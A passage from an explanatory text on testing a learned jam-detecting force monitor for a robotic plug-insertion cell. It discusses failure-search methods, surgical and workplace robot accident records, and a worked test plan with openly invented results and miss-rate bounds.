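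Subset simulation works best when the force rises gradually as conditions get worse. If a plug slides in smoothly at an offset of 0.9 mm but catches on the rim at 1 mm, picking the runs with the highest force may not lead the search to the jam. Other search methods are designed for whole robot systems. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2025), for example, uses gradients to speed up sampling for failures.

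These searches can find real weaknesses, which engineers should reproduce on the robot. The searches give a valid failure rate only if both the assumed distribution and the simulated contact are accurate.

### What accident records show

Public records describe harmful failures that engineers would not want to cause deliberately. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analyzed 10,624 reports about surgical robots sent to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient in 14.7% of the reports, electrical arcing occurred in 10.5%, and instruments moved or operated unintentionally in 8.6%. A force monitor might have helped with some of the unintended movements, but probably not with the arcing.

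These figures don't show how often surgical robots cause harm. Hospitals and manufacturers may leave events out or report them twice, and a report alone doesn't prove that the robot caused the injury. The database also doesn't count the operations that went well, so researchers have to get that number elsewhere. Surgeons controlled these robots directly, so the reports are a poor guide to the mistakes of a learned policy.

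Records of workplace deaths are more complete but less detailed. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths through a keyword search of a national register. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance, so a test plan should cover maintenance as well as normal operation. The register doesn't include minor injuries, near misses or the hours that people spend near robots, so a test plan can't use the 41 deaths to set a target for a monitor's miss rate.

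### A test plan for one insertion cell

Suppose an arm inserts one power plug a minute inside a guarded cell. An independent force limit, supported by separate evidence, protects people who enter for maintenance. The plan is for a learned monitor that should detect jams before they damage a plug or socket. All the results in the table are invented.

| Source | What the engineers do | Result | Claim it supports |
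|---|---|---|---|
| Field records | Read accident and repair reports, then record 5,000 insertions with the monitor silent | 25 jams, all with an alarm | Jams occur in at most 0.74% of insertions, and the monitor misses at most 11% of them |
| Simulation | Recreate 50 recorded insertions, including the jams | Peak forces and rise times match within the normal variation | The simulated forces are realistic under the recorded conditions |
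| Search | Look for likely missed jams, using the recorded offsets and grip angles as p | Two combinations of small errors that the monitor misses | The monitor has these weaknesses, if the real robot reproduces them |
| Staging | Correct the weaknesses, then inject faults until the real arm has jammed 300 times | No misses | The monitor misses less than 1% of jams like these |

The order matters because the recorded insertions provide the distribution for the search, which then suggests which faults to stage. For the final 300 jams, the engineers should draw faults at random from the conditions that cause jams, in proportion to how often those conditions occur. They should also replace the sockets as they wear out. If they change the monitor after the search, they can replay the 25 recorded jams through the new version, but this is a fair test only if they didn't use those jams to make the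 change.

If the staged jams are representative, the monitor misses at most 0.74% × 1%, or one jam in about 13,500 insertions. The natural jams alone support a weaker limit of 0.74% × 11%, or one in about 1,200. In each case, the limits on the jam rate and the miss rate both hold with at least 92.5% confidence if the jams are independent. The stronger claim depends on the staged jams resembling natural ones, which the engineers can test by comparing how force rises in the two groups.

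During operation, the engineers keep recording natural jams and comparing them with those from the search and the staged tests. If a plug jams in a way that neither produced, such as on a moulding flaw in a new batch of sockets, the assumed distribution was incomplete. The engineers then add the flaw to the simulator, stage it on the real arm and withdraw the stronger claim until the monitor passes the new test.
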